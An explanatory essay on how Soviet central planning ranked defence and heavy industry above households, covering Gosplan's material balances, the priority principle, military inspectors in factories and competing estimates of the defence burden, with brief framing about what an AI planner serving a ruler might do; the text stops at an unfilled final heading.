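# Priority sectors and neglected consumers in Soviet planning, and what they suggest about an AI planner serving a ruler

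## How did Soviet planning decide who got what?

From 1928 until 1991 the Soviet Union ran most of its economy by plan. Officials, rather than buyers and sellers, decided how much steel, cloth and meat the country would produce and who would receive it. Under this system the country acquired heavy industry, nuclear weapons and a space programme, while households queued for shoes and sausage. Consumers may have been poor because planning was wasteful, or because the rulers ranked them low. Knowing which mattered more would help us judge whether citizens would gain or lose if a ruler had an AI planner that met the ruler's aims efficiently. If the main problem was waste, a better planner might leave more for everyone, but if it was the rulers' ranking, a better planner might only carry out the same ranking more exactly.

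### From the Politburo to the factory

The Politburo, a small committee of the Communist Party's senior leaders, was at the top. It set goals for how fast industry should grow, how much to invest, and how much to give the armed forces. Departments of the party's Central Committee supervised the planners on the Politburo's behalf, and the Council of Ministers, the Soviet government, issued the decrees that put party policy into effect.

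Gosplan, the State Planning Committee, turned these goals into two main kinds of production and supply plans. The five-year plan, which Gosplan began work on two or three years ahead, set the general direction. The annual plan contained the detailed assignments that ministries and factories had to carry out. The Politburo gave final approval to both, but according to the CIA's *Soviet Military-Economic Planning* (1982), this was largely a formality because Gosplan had been adjusting the draft to the Politburo's wishes all along.

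Kushnirsky worked at a Gosplan research institute in Ukraine for almost 14 years, then emigrated and wrote *Soviet Planning*. The book describes the yearly planning process as one and a half rounds of information. In the first quarter of the year, Gosplan worked out "control figures", rough targets with limits on labour, wages and funds, and sent them down through the ministries to the enterprises. Over the next two quarters, the enterprises filled in the details and sent their own proposals back up. Gosplan then reconciled everything and sent down final targets, which could differ considerably from what an enterprise had proposed.

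Managers and officials bargained throughout the planning cycle. Enterprise managers wanted low output targets and generous supplies, partly because an easy plan meant bigger bonuses and partly because they expected deliveries to arrive late, short or in poor condition. Gosplan knew this and distrusted their figures. Kushnirsky recalled that near the end of the cycle, ministers and the heads of the republics' planning committees came to Gosplan day after day with charts and calculations to ask for more. Gosplan held some resources in reserve for these visits, but never enough to satisfy them all.

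Each ministry ran a branch of the economy, such as coal, chemicals or light industry, and divided its targets among its enterprises. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev, then party leader, replaced most industrial ministries with regional economic councils, but his successors restored the ministries in 1965. Kushnirsky thought the councils had paid more attention to consumer goods, housing and roads, because the local party officials who supervised them wanted these for their own regions. The councils were worse at coordinating large national projects such as the space programme. Restoring the ministries returned control of supplies to Moscow.

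Gossnab, the state committee for materials and equipment, managed supplies. Gosplan might allot a ministry a certain tonnage of rolled steel, and Gossnab would work out the grades and sizes and run warehouses from which ministries drew them. Even so, Gossnab handled only about half the value of rationed goods by the late 1970s, according to the economist Paul Gregory's encyclopedia entry *Bureaucracy, Economic*. Enterprises, at the bottom of the chain, produced the goods, and their managers' careers depended mainly on meeting output targets.

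Gregory (2003), in *Bergson's Basic Hypothesis and the Soviet Archives*, used archives that opened in the early 1990s to study how much the Soviet leaders decided in Stalin's time. He found that they consistently fixed only two things that mattered, the amount of grain the state collected and the division of the investment budget among agencies. Even the investment budget was in current rubles, and nobody seemed to know how much real building those rubles paid for. Ministries and producers settled most of the rest among themselves, although the Politburo also set figures for many other things. Gregory quotes a letter to Stalin from Lazar Kaganovich, one of his closest deputies, dated 2 September 1936, which lists the Politburo's figures for a single quarter: industrial output of 19.7 billion rubles, 91,000 railway wagons to load each day, and 3.1 million tonnes of grain and 360,000 tonnes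 of sugar for sale to the population.

### How planners balanced steel

Gosplan's basic tool was the material balance, a table that compared one product's sources with its uses. The steel figures below are invented, but the headings follow the layout in the CIA's *A Survey of Economic Planning in the USSR* (1957).

| Steel, million tonnes | First draft | After balancing |
|---|---|---|
| Source: production | 100 | 101 |
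| Source: imports | 3 | 4 |
| Source: withdrawals from stocks | 2 | 2 |
| Total sources | 105 | 107 |
| Use: industry (machinery, weapons, appliances) | 69 | 67 |
| Use: construction | 30 | 30 |
| Use: direct sale to households | 3 | 2 |
| Use: exports | 5 | 5 |
| Use: additions to reserves and stocks | 3 | 3 |
| Total uses | 110 | 107 |

In the first draft, the planned uses of steel exceed the sources by 5 million tonnes. Planners could close such a gap by raising the production target, importing more, running down stocks or cutting users' allotments. Here they find 2 million more tonnes and cut allotments by 3 million. Which users lost steel depended on their rank.

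The industrial figure came from "norms", meaning the quantity of an input that planners allowed for each unit of output. To find how much steel tractor factories needed, a planner multiplied the steel allowed per tractor by the planned number of tractors. The CIA noted that in the 1950s planners took the norms for materials from a selected group of the most efficient plants rather than from the average plant. This put pressure on other plants to economise, and it meant that an ordinary factory started the year with less than it usually needed. For goods sold to households, planners used a cruder method, starting from what shops had received the year before and revising it using current information.

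A change in one balance disturbed others. If each tonne of steel takes 0.8 tonnes of coal, the extra million tonnes of steel in the table needs another 800,000 tonnes of coal. The mines then need more electricity and machinery to dig it, and making the machinery takes more steel. Soviet statisticians compiled input-output tables, which show the flows between all branches and in principle let a planner calculate all these requirements together, but Gosplan made little use of them. In a trial in 1972–73, the ministries' institutes calculated coefficients for their branches, but they would have had to redo the work whenever Gosplan changed a target, and Gosplan judged the gains not worth the effort. Kushnirsky gives another reason. An input-output calculation starts with what final users want and works back to production, but Soviet planners found it easier to fix output first and then decide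 how much of each user's demand to satisfy.

According to the CIA, by the early 1980s Gosplan kept balances for about 2,000 critical products and Gossnab for at least 7,500 more. Kushnirsky also puts the number at more than 2,000 for Gosplan's 1981 annual plan, compared with about 400 for the five-year plan that began that year.

A balance shows that total supply and total planned use agree, but not whether a tonne of steel would do more good in a tractor or a refrigerator. Gosplan's central departments had the authority, in theory, to look for the best allocation, but the CIA judged that they lacked the staff, equipment and information to do it routinely. They could not run a model large enough for the thousands of products concerned, and even with one they would have needed much better data before relying on it. A far more capable planner might do this part of the job better, but someone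 would still have to define "best" for it.

### Why money alone did not secure goods

In a market economy, a shortage of coats raises their price. Some buyers drop out, and the higher profit draws more cloth and labour into making coats. In the Soviet Union, officials set most prices and left many unchanged for years, so a shortage had neither effect. The wholesale price was the planned cost plus a fixed rate of profit, and the retail price added a tax and the shop's margin. When more people wanted coats, the queue grew, but the coat factory got no more wool unless a planner allotted it some.

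Profit did not attract resources either. In the mid-1950s, according to the CIA, light industry, which made most clothing and textiles, earned about three times the rate of profit of heavy industry. It still could not outbid other industries for materials, because an enterprise needed a government allotment as well as rubles. Around the time of Stalin's death in 1953, the government was directly allotting more than 1,600 products. Households were freer, since they could buy or refuse what was in the shops, but their choices had little effect on what the shops received.

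Shops ran short partly because the state paid out more in wages than the goods it offered were worth at the prices it set. The CIA traced the problem to 1928, when forced industrialisation began and enterprises regularly overspent their wage plans. After 1947 the government made it worse by cutting retail prices too far, at times for goods that were already scarce. Economists call this repressed inflation. Because prices can't rise, the excess money leads to queues and idle savings.

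The Hungarian economist János Kornai called an economy in which demand for goods at official prices persistently exceeds supply a "shortage economy". Shortage in this sense is different from poverty, because a government could end the queue for coats overnight by doubling the price, and the country would have no more coats than before. Queues are therefore good evidence that prices were too low, but they don't by themselves show how much output went to other uses instead of to consumers.

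People who could not get what they wanted from the state often turned to the second economy, the legal and illegal private production and trade outside the plan. The legal part included family garden plots, privately built houses and licensed repair work. Greenslade (1980), in *Regional Dimensions of the "Second Economy" in the USSR*, estimated that it made up a little over 5 percent of national output in 1976 and somewhat under 10 percent of consumption. Its share was far larger for some foods. Private plots, on 3 percent of the sown land, grew 59 percent of the country's potatoes in 1975. Peasants could sell such produce at urban markets, where prices moved with demand.

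Nobody could reliably measure the illegal part of the second economy, which included theft from state enterprises, bribery and the resale of scarce goods at a profit. Repressed inflation fed it because people had more money than they could spend in the shops, but Pickersgill (1980) points out that a second economy can exist without repressed inflation. Wrong relative prices, bans on private business and poor policing of state property can each make it profitable. Some of what households consumed therefore never appeared in the plan, and part of that came from state supplies meant for somebody else.

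### Producer goods, consumer goods and planners' preferences

Soviet planners divided industrial output into two groups, a division that goes back to Karl Marx. Group A was producer goods, such as machine tools, iron ore and cement. Group B was consumer goods, such as food, clothing and household appliances. Some products fit both groups. Sugar could go to families or to confectionery factories, and electricity could light a flat or run a mill. The statistical office issued coefficients for splitting such products, and two sections of Gosplan applied them. Kushnirsky doubted that the results were precise.

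Official doctrine held that Group A had to grow faster than Group B. Kushnirsky did not think this followed from Marx's own scheme, and he suspected that officials were using theory to explain what they were doing anyway. Fast growth in Group A does not by itself prove neglect, since a country that wants more shirts may first need more looms. But consumers gain only when the new capacity is used to make shirts. In the plan for 1971–75, the leadership scheduled Group B to grow faster than Group A, but Group A still grew faster.

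Economists call the aims behind such choices "planners' preferences". Ericson's *Planners' Preferences* credits the term to the American economist Abram Bergson, who used it in his 1961 study of Soviet national income. Bergson contrasted it with consumer sovereignty, in which people's purchases, working through prices, steer what an economy produces. The term is slightly misleading, because the preferences that counted were those of the party leadership, not Gosplan's staff. The CIA wrote in 1957 that the leadership in effect treated consumption as a cost of production. The leaders wanted as much output and as little consumption as possible, so that more remained for investment and defence.

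A weakness of this idea is that if an economist infers the leaders' preferences from what the economy produced, every result looks intended, including the mistakes. Ericson warns that the term sometimes served only to rationalise decisions after the fact. Bergson expected the investment plan to be the best guide to what the leaders wanted, and Gregory's archival work largely supports him for the Stalin years, since investment was one of the two things the Politburo actually controlled. Investment in steelworks year after year is decent evidence of what Stalin wanted, but an empty shoe shop in one town may only mean that a train was late.

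### What the leaders promised, 1928–1991

The leaders' public positions on consumer goods shifted over the decades, often for political reasons. The years are when each man led the party, except for Georgy Malenkov, who headed the government while Khrushchev was building his power in the party.

| Leader | Years | Stated position on consumer goods |
|---|---|---|
| Joseph Stalin | 1928–53 | Put heavy industry first. The second five-year plan, from 1933, gave consumer goods somewhat more room, and in 1935 he declared that life had become "more joyous". |
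| Georgy Malenkov | 1953–55 | Promised a sharp rise in consumer goods within two or three years. |
| Nikita Khrushchev | 1953–64 | Defended heavy industry against Malenkov, then pledged in 1957 to catch up with the United States in meat and milk per person. In 1961 the party promised abundance by 1980. |
| Leonid Brezhnev | 1964–82 | Declared higher living standards the main task of the 1971–75 plan. |
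| Yuri Andropov | 1982–84 | Tied better living standards to discipline and higher productivity. |
| Konstantin Chernenko | 1984–85 | Repeated Brezhnev's promises of more food and consumer goods. |
| Mikhail Gorbachev | 1985–91 | Launched a programme in 1985 to expand consumer goods and services up to the year 2000. |

Despite Malenkov's promise, the CIA found no sign that he meant to make satisfying ordinary citizens' wants the purpose of the economy. In its view, Stalin's successors gave farming and housing a slightly larger share of investment because they thought continued growth required it.

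## How did priority work when supplies ran short?

Soviet planners set targets that enterprises could barely reach, so some material ran short in most years. Officials followed the priority principle in deciding who would go without, supplying higher-ranked users in full before lower-ranked ones. Households and social services came under the residual principle, which gave them what the ranked users left. In *The Changing Soviet Priority Economy*, Hildebrandt and Staugaard (1991) quote Mikhail Gorbachev using the term "residual principle" when he complained that social and cultural programmes had received only what remained in the budget after allocations to production.

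The ranking mattered first when planners wrote the plan and again when they carried it out.

### The military's place in the plan

The leaders fixed defence spending and the main weapons programmes before most other targets. Gosplan then worked out what industry had to produce for the armed forces and divided the remaining resources among everyone else. According to a 1982 CIA account, civilian departments could propose only minor revisions after that. They could take a serious grievance to the Council of Ministers but had trouble making a case there. Secrecy rules kept most Gosplan staff from knowing what resources the military received, let alone how it used them.

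The General Staff routinely reviewed civilian industrial plans and proposed changes when it thought a plan put military needs at risk. Military officers also made up most of Gosplan's military-economic department, which oversaw planning in the nine ministries that produced weapons.

The military still lost some disputes. Gosplan had to carry out all of the leaders' aims, and it sometimes challenged military claims that interfered with other aims. The CIA thought that part of the military's advantage came from the order in which Gosplan set targets. Gosplan could not calculate military and civilian targets together, so it took the military ones more or less as given and did not routinely work out which civilian goods the country was giving up. The CIA suggested that setting both at once might have reduced this advantage. Better planning tools might therefore have helped consumers somewhat,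 at least where the leaders neglected them out of ignorance rather than by choice.

### Ten missing units of steel

Suppose a plan allots 100 units of steel among three users, but only 90 arrive. The table compares the priority principle with an equal percentage cut for everyone.

| User, by rank | Planned | Under the priority principle | Under equal cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence | 20 | 20 | 18 |
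| Heavy industry | 30 | 30 | 27 |
| Consumer goods | 50 | 40 | 45 |
| Total | 100 | 90 | 90 |

Under the priority principle, consumer goods lose 20 percent of their steel and the other users lose nothing. The smaller the lowest-ranked user's share, the larger the percentage it loses in a given shortage. If consumer goods had started with 25 of the 100 units, they would have lost 40 percent in the same shortage.

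The CIA found that when a shortage forced Gosplan to adjust a plan, it directed resources to the affected users in order of priority, with the military at or near the top. Often Gosplan didn't need to step in, because factory managers had already made the same choice. The plan specified military orders in detail, with quantities and deadlines, officials monitored them closely, and managers' bonuses and careers depended on them. A manager who was short of steel would usually do better to finish the military order and delay the civilian one.

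Consumers did not always come last, however. Hildebrandt and Staugaard reproduce a ranking of supply priorities that Gossnab's journal published in November 1967. Military production came first and current industrial production second. Consumption was third, ahead of stocks, repairs and, in last place, capital construction. Construction's low rank may help explain why the country had so many unfinished building sites. Ranking consumption above construction did not necessarily help households, because construction included blocks of flats.

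### Priority as a constraint

Ericson (1988), in *Priority, Duality, and Penetration in the Soviet Command Economy*, built a small mathematical model of this behaviour for RAND, an American research organisation. He argued that priority means different things before and after the plan takes effect. While planners are writing the plan, defence is a heavily weighted goal, and they can trade some of it for other things. Once the plan is in force, the defence target becomes a constraint that they must meet if feasible, whatever they have to give up elsewhere.

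The model has two sectors. One covers defence and heavy industry, and the other covers everything else. Let *P* be what the priority sector delivers to final users, *C* what the rest of the economy delivers to them, and *D* the priority target. During the year, planners solve this problem:

maximise *C*, subject to *P* ≥ *D*

The planners also face limits on labour and factory capacity, and each sector needs some of the other's output as an input. In Ericson's model, they won't let *P* fall below *D* for any amount of extra food, whereas in a standard economic model they would give up a little defence for enough food.

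One of several predictions Ericson drew from this is that output will vary more in the low-ranked sector. In the steel example, suppose deliveries over three years are 90, 100 and 110 units, and any surplus goes to consumer goods. Consumer goods then get 40, 50 and 60 units, while defence and heavy industry get the same amount every year. A 10 percent swing in steel supplies becomes a 20 percent swing for consumer goods.

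He also predicted more spare capacity in the priority sector. Because *D* has to be met even in bad years, planners build enough plant for the worst year they can reasonably foresee, and some of it stands idle in a normal year. This lowers the sector's output per worker and per machine. Building factories that can switch quickly between civilian and military work also lowers it, because they need dual-purpose equipment and wider production lines and lose the benefits of specialising.

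Finally, the priority sector's use of inputs will have little to do with how scarce they are elsewhere. Ericson thought that Soviet heavy industry's products were underpriced. A weapons designer trying to keep costs down would then appear thrifty while using too much of these products.

Ericson concluded that priority is effective but inefficient. The high-ranked sector meets its targets and seems well run, while much of the inefficiency shows up as poor results in other sectors. Part of the difference in performance between a missile plant and a shoe factory came from the missile plant's right to take supplies first, though a visitor might attribute it all to management.

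Ericson called his models extreme and unrealistic. They assume that defence had near-absolute priority, so they aren't evidence that it did. He thought their predictions fitted much of what Western economists knew about the Soviet Union, but he did not test them statistically.

### How a shortage grew as it moved down the ranking

The users in the steel example are separate, but real industries supply one another. Hildebrandt and Staugaard, who also worked at RAND, modelled an economy with four sectors: defence, heavy industry, light industry and infrastructure. Light industry mostly makes consumer goods, and infrastructure includes transport and communications, which the other three sectors need. Their invented plan delivers 20 units of defence, 30 of investment goods and 50 of consumption. They then made infrastructure less productive, as if the railways had run into trouble, and compared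 rules for sharing out what remained.

The figures below follow from their input-output table when infrastructure loses 10 percent of its capacity.

| Rule | Defence | Investment | Consumption | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 20 | 30 | 50 | 100 |
| Strict priority for defence, then heavy industry | 20 | 34.5 | 32 | 86.5 |
| Equal percentage cuts | 18 | 27 | 45 | 90 |
| Greatest total value at plan prices | 14 | 31.5 | 50 | 95.5 |

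Under strict priority, a 10 percent loss of infrastructure cuts consumption by 36 percent. Light industry has to absorb the whole loss, so its supply of infrastructure services drops from 5 units to 3.5. Without enough transport, it can't use all its workers, machines and materials, and its output falls from 60 to 42. Heavy industry still takes the 10 units it needs from light industry, which leaves 32 for households instead of 50. Investment ends up above plan because heavy industry now has to send fewer goods to light industry.

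The last rule gives scarce infrastructure to the sector that can produce the most value with it. In this model, one unit of infrastructure supports 12 units of light industry output but only 4 units of defence output, so defence bears the loss. Hildebrandt and Staugaard also describe a milder version of priority, in which defence gives up a little during a severe shortage to prevent economic or political disruption. They thought Soviet leaders sometimes did this.

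These numbers are only illustrative. The model assumes that factories need inputs in fixed proportions, which exaggerates the damage, since real managers can sometimes find substitutes. The loss also depends on the shortage. If the lowest-ranked sector gets the least value from the scarce input, following the ranking causes no loss.

The model shows why it is hard to separate waste from the effects of ranking some sectors above others. Total output falls by 13.5 units under strict priority but by only 4.5 under the last rule. Idle workers in a Soviet textile mill could be the result of bad planning or of planners doing what the leaders wanted. A leader who valued weapons far above their official prices might not consider the lower output a loss.

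In Ericson's model, planners hold idle capacity in reserve in the high-ranked sector, while in this model the low-ranked sector has idle resources because its inputs have failed to arrive. Hildebrandt and Staugaard saw this as a difference of emphasis, and an economy could easily have both kinds of idleness.

### Who enforced the ranking

Managers did not always respect the leaders' ranking. Many enterprises relied on a *tolkach*, or "pusher", to get scarce inputs, often by semi-legal or illegal means. Hildebrandt and Staugaard also modelled what happens when light industry's pushers get the infrastructure they need while officials allocate everything else by rank. In their model, defence then misses its target, and some inputs go unused because a factory that has secured one may be short of another.

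The leadership relied on the Military-Industrial Commission (VPK, from its Russian initials) to enforce its priorities. The VPK oversaw the main weapons programmes, monitored production in the nine defence ministries and worked with Gosplan to make sure resources were available. When a bottleneck appeared, it gave defence priority. The defence ministries also made many of their own parts and materials to depend less on civilian suppliers.

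Becker (1986), in *Soviet Central Decisionmaking and Economic Growth*, considered priority the main tool Soviet leaders had for enforcing their goals. He thought it worked best when a body like the VPK backed it. Civilian programmes had no such body, so a high ranking helped them less than it helped military programmes. The development of West Siberian gas, for example, was the centrepiece of the 1981–85 plan, but Becker compared it to a military campaign without a commanding officer.

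The armed forces also had their own inspectors in the factories, called military representatives. Harrison and Markevich studied them in *The Soviet Market for Weapons*, using archives from the Stalin period. A representative could enter any part of the factory at any hour, read its technical documents, reject substandard goods and, if necessary, stop production. The defence ministry paid the representatives, who were not allowed to accept rewards from the factory. In 1930 one of the army's purchasing departments had 263 local agents. By 1940 the military representatives and their staff numbered more than 20,000.

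Military representatives rejected a lot of what factories produced. In early 1934, the Tula gun factory had to present 3,000 carbines for inspection 23,000 times, almost eight times each. At one munitions factory in 1940, the factory's own inspectors scrapped 2.74 percent of 6.6 million shell cases, and the military representative scrapped a further 10.5 percent. The factory's inspectors worked for its managers, who wanted to meet the output target. These inspectors also earned less than the military's inspection staff. At one factory in 1947, they averaged 400 rubles a month with bonuses, compared with 600 for the civilians who assisted the military representatives and up to 2,000 for the officers.

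Greenslade, in *The Many Burdens of Defense in the Soviet Union*, gave three reasons why the military was much better than civilian industry at developing new products and getting them into production. Its priority made supply problems easier to overcome, and the Communist Party interfered less in its work. But he thought the most important reason was that the armed forces, who would use the weapons, closely supervised their development and production. Civilian industry had no such supervision by its customers at any stage. A family could refuse to buy a bad refrigerator, but nobody represented buyers in the factory. If Greenslade was right, giving civilian factories more steel would have produced more refrigerators, but not necessarily better ones.

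### Why the army still had to compromise

Even with inspectors on site, the army was in a weak bargaining position because it often could not switch suppliers. Harrison and Markevich illustrate this with an invented order for guns. A good gun costs the factory 1,000 rubles to make and is worth the same amount to the army. A poor one costs 500 to make but is worth only 250 to the army. The army pays 100,000 rubles for 100 good guns, and the factory delivers 40 good ones and 60 poor ones. The delivery is worth 55,000 rubles to the army, so it has lost 45,000. If finding another supplier would also cost 45,000, the army gains nothing by switching.

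Both sides could do better with fewer guns of higher quality. The mixed delivery cost the factory 70,000 rubles, and for the same money it could have made 70 good guns. But the factory would then be 30 guns short of its plan, so it would agree only if the army promised not to report the shortfall. Harrison and Markevich found that inspectors and their superiors tended to overlook missing quantities and even helped to hide them from the leadership. So the army, the highest-ranked customer in the country, could get less than planned while the official records showed no shortfall.

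The army also accepted lower quality when it badly needed equipment. During the Second World War, more than half the tanks it took from one large factory each year had at least one recorded defect, and in 1942, 93 percent did. Military representatives eventually accepted 99 percent of the tanks that factories across the industry supplied in July 1943. Soviet weapons were good enough to win the war, but that does not mean the army received what it had ordered.

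### Did a high rank guarantee good results?

The army sometimes complained that it was losing out to civilians. In February 1935 the defence commissar, Kliment Voroshilov, accused heavy industry of missing its military targets for the previous year and favouring civilian customers. Harrison (2001), in *Providing for Defense*, traced the dispute through the archives. An investigation showed that Voroshilov's staff had miscounted and only his aircraft figures were correct. Such complaints are weak evidence of neglect unless someone has checked the numbers.

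Even defence plants ran short of supplies. The 1939 rules for military representatives required them to report any shortage of raw materials or semi-finished goods at their factory, which suggests such shortages were fairly common. Harrison and Markevich, in *Hierarchies and Markets*, say that in times of general shortage the army's high priority secured it much of what it needed, but not everything. They also note that managers often had to buy inputs on illegal markets or bribe suppliers to meet their production quotas. According to Harrison, some producers of goods with both military and civilian uses made defective ones on purpose, so that the army would reject them and the producers could sell them elsewhere for more money.

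Priority helped the Soviet space programme launch the first satellite in 1957 and put the first person into orbit in 1961. Sergei Korolev, who led this work, had spent part of the 1930s on a rocket aircraft that flew at no more than 140 kilometres an hour for less than two minutes. The authorities arrested him and sentenced him to ten years of forced labour. Harrison points out that Soviet leaders could not reliably tell a promising project from a hopeless one while work was under way, in rocketry or any other field of military research, so they could keep a project supplied for years and still get nothing from it.

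The Soviet attempt to land cosmonauts on the Moon failed. Its rocket, the N1, was lost in all four test launches between 1969 and 1972, and the government later cancelled it. Writing in about 1970, Greenslade suggested that the space programme had fallen behind partly because the armed forces controlled it and treated space as a secondary goal. The United States had set up a new agency with space as its main task. On this account, the Soviet programme suffered because it had lower priority within the military, even though the military itself ranked first.

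Computing lagged too, despite its military value. From the late 1960s the Soviet Union based its main series of large computers on IBM's American System/360 design. In 1986, Becker judged that the defence industry's scientific and technical base was inadequate for modern weapons and needed closer ties with civilian science.

Heavy industry also ranked near the top, but the pressure on it was mainly to produce more. Gorbachev said that the drive for gross output, especially in heavy industry, had become an end in itself. Poor materials could then cause problems in the sectors that priority was supposed to protect. A Soviet report on defective tanks, translated in Tank Archives' *HPZ BT-7 and T-35 Woes* (2013), described two types of ball bearing as unfit for tanks because of poor metal and heat treatment. According to the report, when another part began to fail, the head of the factory's tank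 laboratory had it hidden so that the military representatives would not find out and stop accepting tanks. Harrison and Markevich report that military representatives at an aircraft factory in 1939 silently allowed iron rivets in place of chrome-molybdenum ones.

Priority also lost some of its force as the leaders gave it to more projects. By about 1980, according to a Soviet estimate, special high-priority programmes took up to 25 percent of development resources. Becker thought that the largest of these had diluted the military's priority, which had already weakened in the mid-1970s. Weapons were also becoming more complex, and the defence ministries needed more from outside suppliers. Hildebrandt and Staugaard suggest that strict priority may have been self-defeating in the long run, because a modern military had to draw on the civilian industries that low priority had held back.

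## How much did defence take from consumers?

The armed forces came first when supplies ran short, but how much they took from households also depended on their size. Economists usually measure the defence burden as the military's share of gross national product (GNP), the value of all the goods and services a country produces in a year. Estimates for the Soviet Union in 1980 run from under 3 percent to more than 20. Most Western specialists put the share between 13 and 17 percent, at least twice the American figure.

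### Estimates of the defence burden

In the 1970s and early 1980s the Soviet government published a single figure for defence in its yearly budget, always between 17 and 18 billion rubles. Harrison (2003), in *How Much Did the Soviets Really Spend on Defence?*, calls this figure a transparent lie. Officials had recorded the cost of weapons and military research as spending on the civilian economy. According to former officials, the leaders hoped a low figure would help them in arms control talks.

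Instead of using the official figure, CIA analysts counted or estimated the missiles, ships, aircraft and soldiers, multiplied each number by a price in rubles, and added the results. According to the CIA's *The Economic Impact of Soviet Military Spending* (1975), the estimates were good for large visible weapons and military pay, but weaker for research, maintenance and general support. Prices were harder to estimate. For equipment that made up about 40 percent of defence spending, analysts estimated what it would have cost in the United States and converted that to rubles using ratios from a sample of similar goods.

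On this basis the CIA put defence at 6–8 percent of GNP in 1973. In 1976 it roughly doubled its estimate, after new intelligence put 1970 spending at 50 billion rubles, more than twice the CIA's figure. The agency insisted that it was already correcting its prices and would have raised the estimate anyway. The CIA's *Rubles* (1985), a set of briefing papers for the White House, gives a later series in which defence takes a steady 13–14 percent of GNP from 1965 onwards in constant prices, and 14–16 percent by the early 1980s in current prices.

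If the CIA was right that the error lay in its prices, the Soviet Union had the forces the agency thought it had but paid about twice as much for them as the agency had estimated. Its arms industry would then have been less efficient than it had looked. The revision also changed the trend. In 1975 the CIA believed that the defence share had fallen from 15 percent in 1951 to 6 percent in 1974, and that the strain had probably eased. The later series shows no such easing after 1965.

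William Lee, a former CIA employee who became one of its fiercest critics, worked from published Soviet statistics. He took the output of the machinery industry, subtracted what went to factories, households and stocks, and treated the rest as weapons. With this method, a small percentage error in total output or civilian uses can produce a large percentage error in the estimate for weapons. Suppose machinery output is 200 and civilian uses are 150, so weapons are 50. An analyst who overestimates civilian uses by 10 percent will put weapons at 35, which is 30 percent too low.

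Other estimators also decoded Soviet statistics. The US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) added parts of other budget lines to the official defence figure. Dmitri Steinberg tried to reconstruct the hidden flows in the national accounts. Harrison compares their results for 1980.

| Estimate for 1980 | Billion rubles | Percent of GNP |
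|---|---|---|
| Official budget at the time | 17.1 | 2.8 |
| SIPRI | 48.7 | 7.9 |
| Official figure as later revised | 48.9 | 7.9 |
| Steinberg | 81.2 | 13.1 |
| CIA | 94 | 15.2 |
| Lee | 93–106 | 15.0–17.1 |
| DIA | 96–107 | 15.5–17.3 |

Lee and the CIA accused each other of bad faith, yet their figures nearly match. Because they used different methods, the agreement is some reason to trust the 13–17 percent range.

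### What Gorbachev's government admitted

A Hoover Institution article uses the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a defence industry manager and arms control negotiator, to follow the argument over whether to publish the true figure for defence spending. Gorbachev wanted the West to believe his talk of openness. In April 1987 Oleg Beliakov, the party secretary for the defence industry, suggested making up an acceptable number that would include the published 20 billion rubles and, as a share of national output, be "not worse" than the figures for capitalist countries.

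Kataev thought the main opponent of disclosure was Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, chief of the General Staff. Akhromeev feared that the true figure would seem too small to believe. By Kataev's account, he also found it useful for people to believe "myths about large outlays" on the military, because they helped justify the low standard of living. If so, at least one senior commander thought defence spending explained less of the country's poverty than people believed.

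On 30 May 1989 Gorbachev announced a defence budget of 77.3 billion rubles, or 8.4 percent of national output. CIA analysts thought the true figure could be 130–160 billion. Steinberg's upper limit was 133 billion, about 15 percent of output. Harrison judged the announced figure "probably better than a half-truth" in *Secrets, Lies, and Half Truths*.

Much of the gap came from subsidies. In 1988 the armed forces paid 34.2 billion rubles for weapons and equipment, but Steinberg estimated that subsidies to arms factories and their suppliers, and from civilian to military production, added another 44.7 billion. By that estimate, a ruble in the military budget bought weapons that cost about 2.3 rubles to make. CIA analysts suspected that the government did not know the full scale of these subsidies. Leaders who thought weapons cost less than half their real price might well order more of them.

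### The Konoplev report

A higher figure comes from a photocopy that someone sent, unasked, to the economist Peter Wiles in 1991 or 1992. The thirteen-page typed document is dated 7 January 1981 and bears the name of Boris Konoplev, the party chief of the Perm region, a centre of the arms industry. It gives defence spending in 1980 as 165.6 billion rubles. Harrison removed military construction, pensions and rent for foreign bases to bring the figure closer to international accounting rules. That left 138.1 billion, or 22.3 percent of GNP, close to Germany's share in 1939.

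Harrison was not sure the document was genuine. Nobody had previously heard of the commission that Konoplev supposedly chaired. The figures are also neater than those in real budgets. Spending rises by exactly 6.36 billion rubles in each of three successive years, and upkeep of the armed forces takes exactly 40 percent of the five-year total. Most of the excess over the official figures is in upkeep and construction, whereas specialists had expected to find hidden costs in weapons.

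The Ministry of Defence may have given Konoplev's staff only rough percentages, and they calculated the ruble figures from them. Harrison could not see what anyone would gain from a forgery. He gave the document 21 points out of 40 on four tests of authenticity, with none for agreement with other evidence. The document is too weak to overturn the 13–17 percent range.

### How households got the remainder

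Harrison also explains how military spending came at the expense of household consumption. Supply plans set how much of each product the country would make, but many products could go to several users. A tonne of cement could go into a flat, a factory or a barracks. The military and investment budgets determined who got what by giving the armed forces and enterprises rubles to claim their share. No similar decision fixed the total for households, who got what was left. Stalin and his circle seem to have spent much more time on these two budgets than on the draft supply plans.

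The invented figures below show the mechanism. They leave out what factories use up in production.

| Goods | Total | Armed forces | Investment | Households |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food, clothing and other consumables | 50 | 5 | 0 | 45 |
| Fuel, building materials and other general-purpose goods | 30 | 4 | 16 | 10 |
| Machinery | 20 | 6 | 14 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 15 | 30 | 55 |

Suppose the leaders raise the military budget from 15 to 20 and the armed forces spend the extra 5 on machinery. Enterprises can now get only 9 units of machinery. Their investment budget is still 30, so they take 21 units of general-purpose goods instead of 16. Households are left with 5 of those instead of 10, and their total falls from 55 to 50. Household consumption falls by the full increase in military spending, even though the army took nothing extra that a family could have eaten or worn. Raising the investment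 budget by 5 instead would have reduced household consumption by the same amount.

Harrison adds that this account may overstate the power of budgets. Some prices rose when buyers had more to spend on the same goods, so a larger budget did not always buy more. The armed forces also did not always spend their full budgets.

### Defence or investment?

Investment took a larger share of output than defence did. The CIA estimated that in 1973 consumption was 60 percent of GNP, investment 27 percent, defence 7 percent and other uses 6 percent. Even if defence was 13–14 percent, as later estimated, investment was about twice as large. Only the Konoplev figure puts defence close to investment.

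Investment and defence both took resources from consumption, but investment could raise household consumption later. A new shoe factory leaves households with less today but may supply them with more shoes in future, and investment also included housing. A tank benefits them only through the security it provides. Soviet households could therefore have benefited from a high investment rate if the money had gone into things they wanted and produced good returns. By 1970, Greenslade thought the return on Soviet investment had become very low.

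Becker (1981), in *The Burden of Soviet Defense*, asked why the military budget kept rising for two decades while economic growth slowed. He doubted that outside threats explained much of the increase, and put more weight on the leaders' own view of national priorities.

### What would a smaller army have bought?

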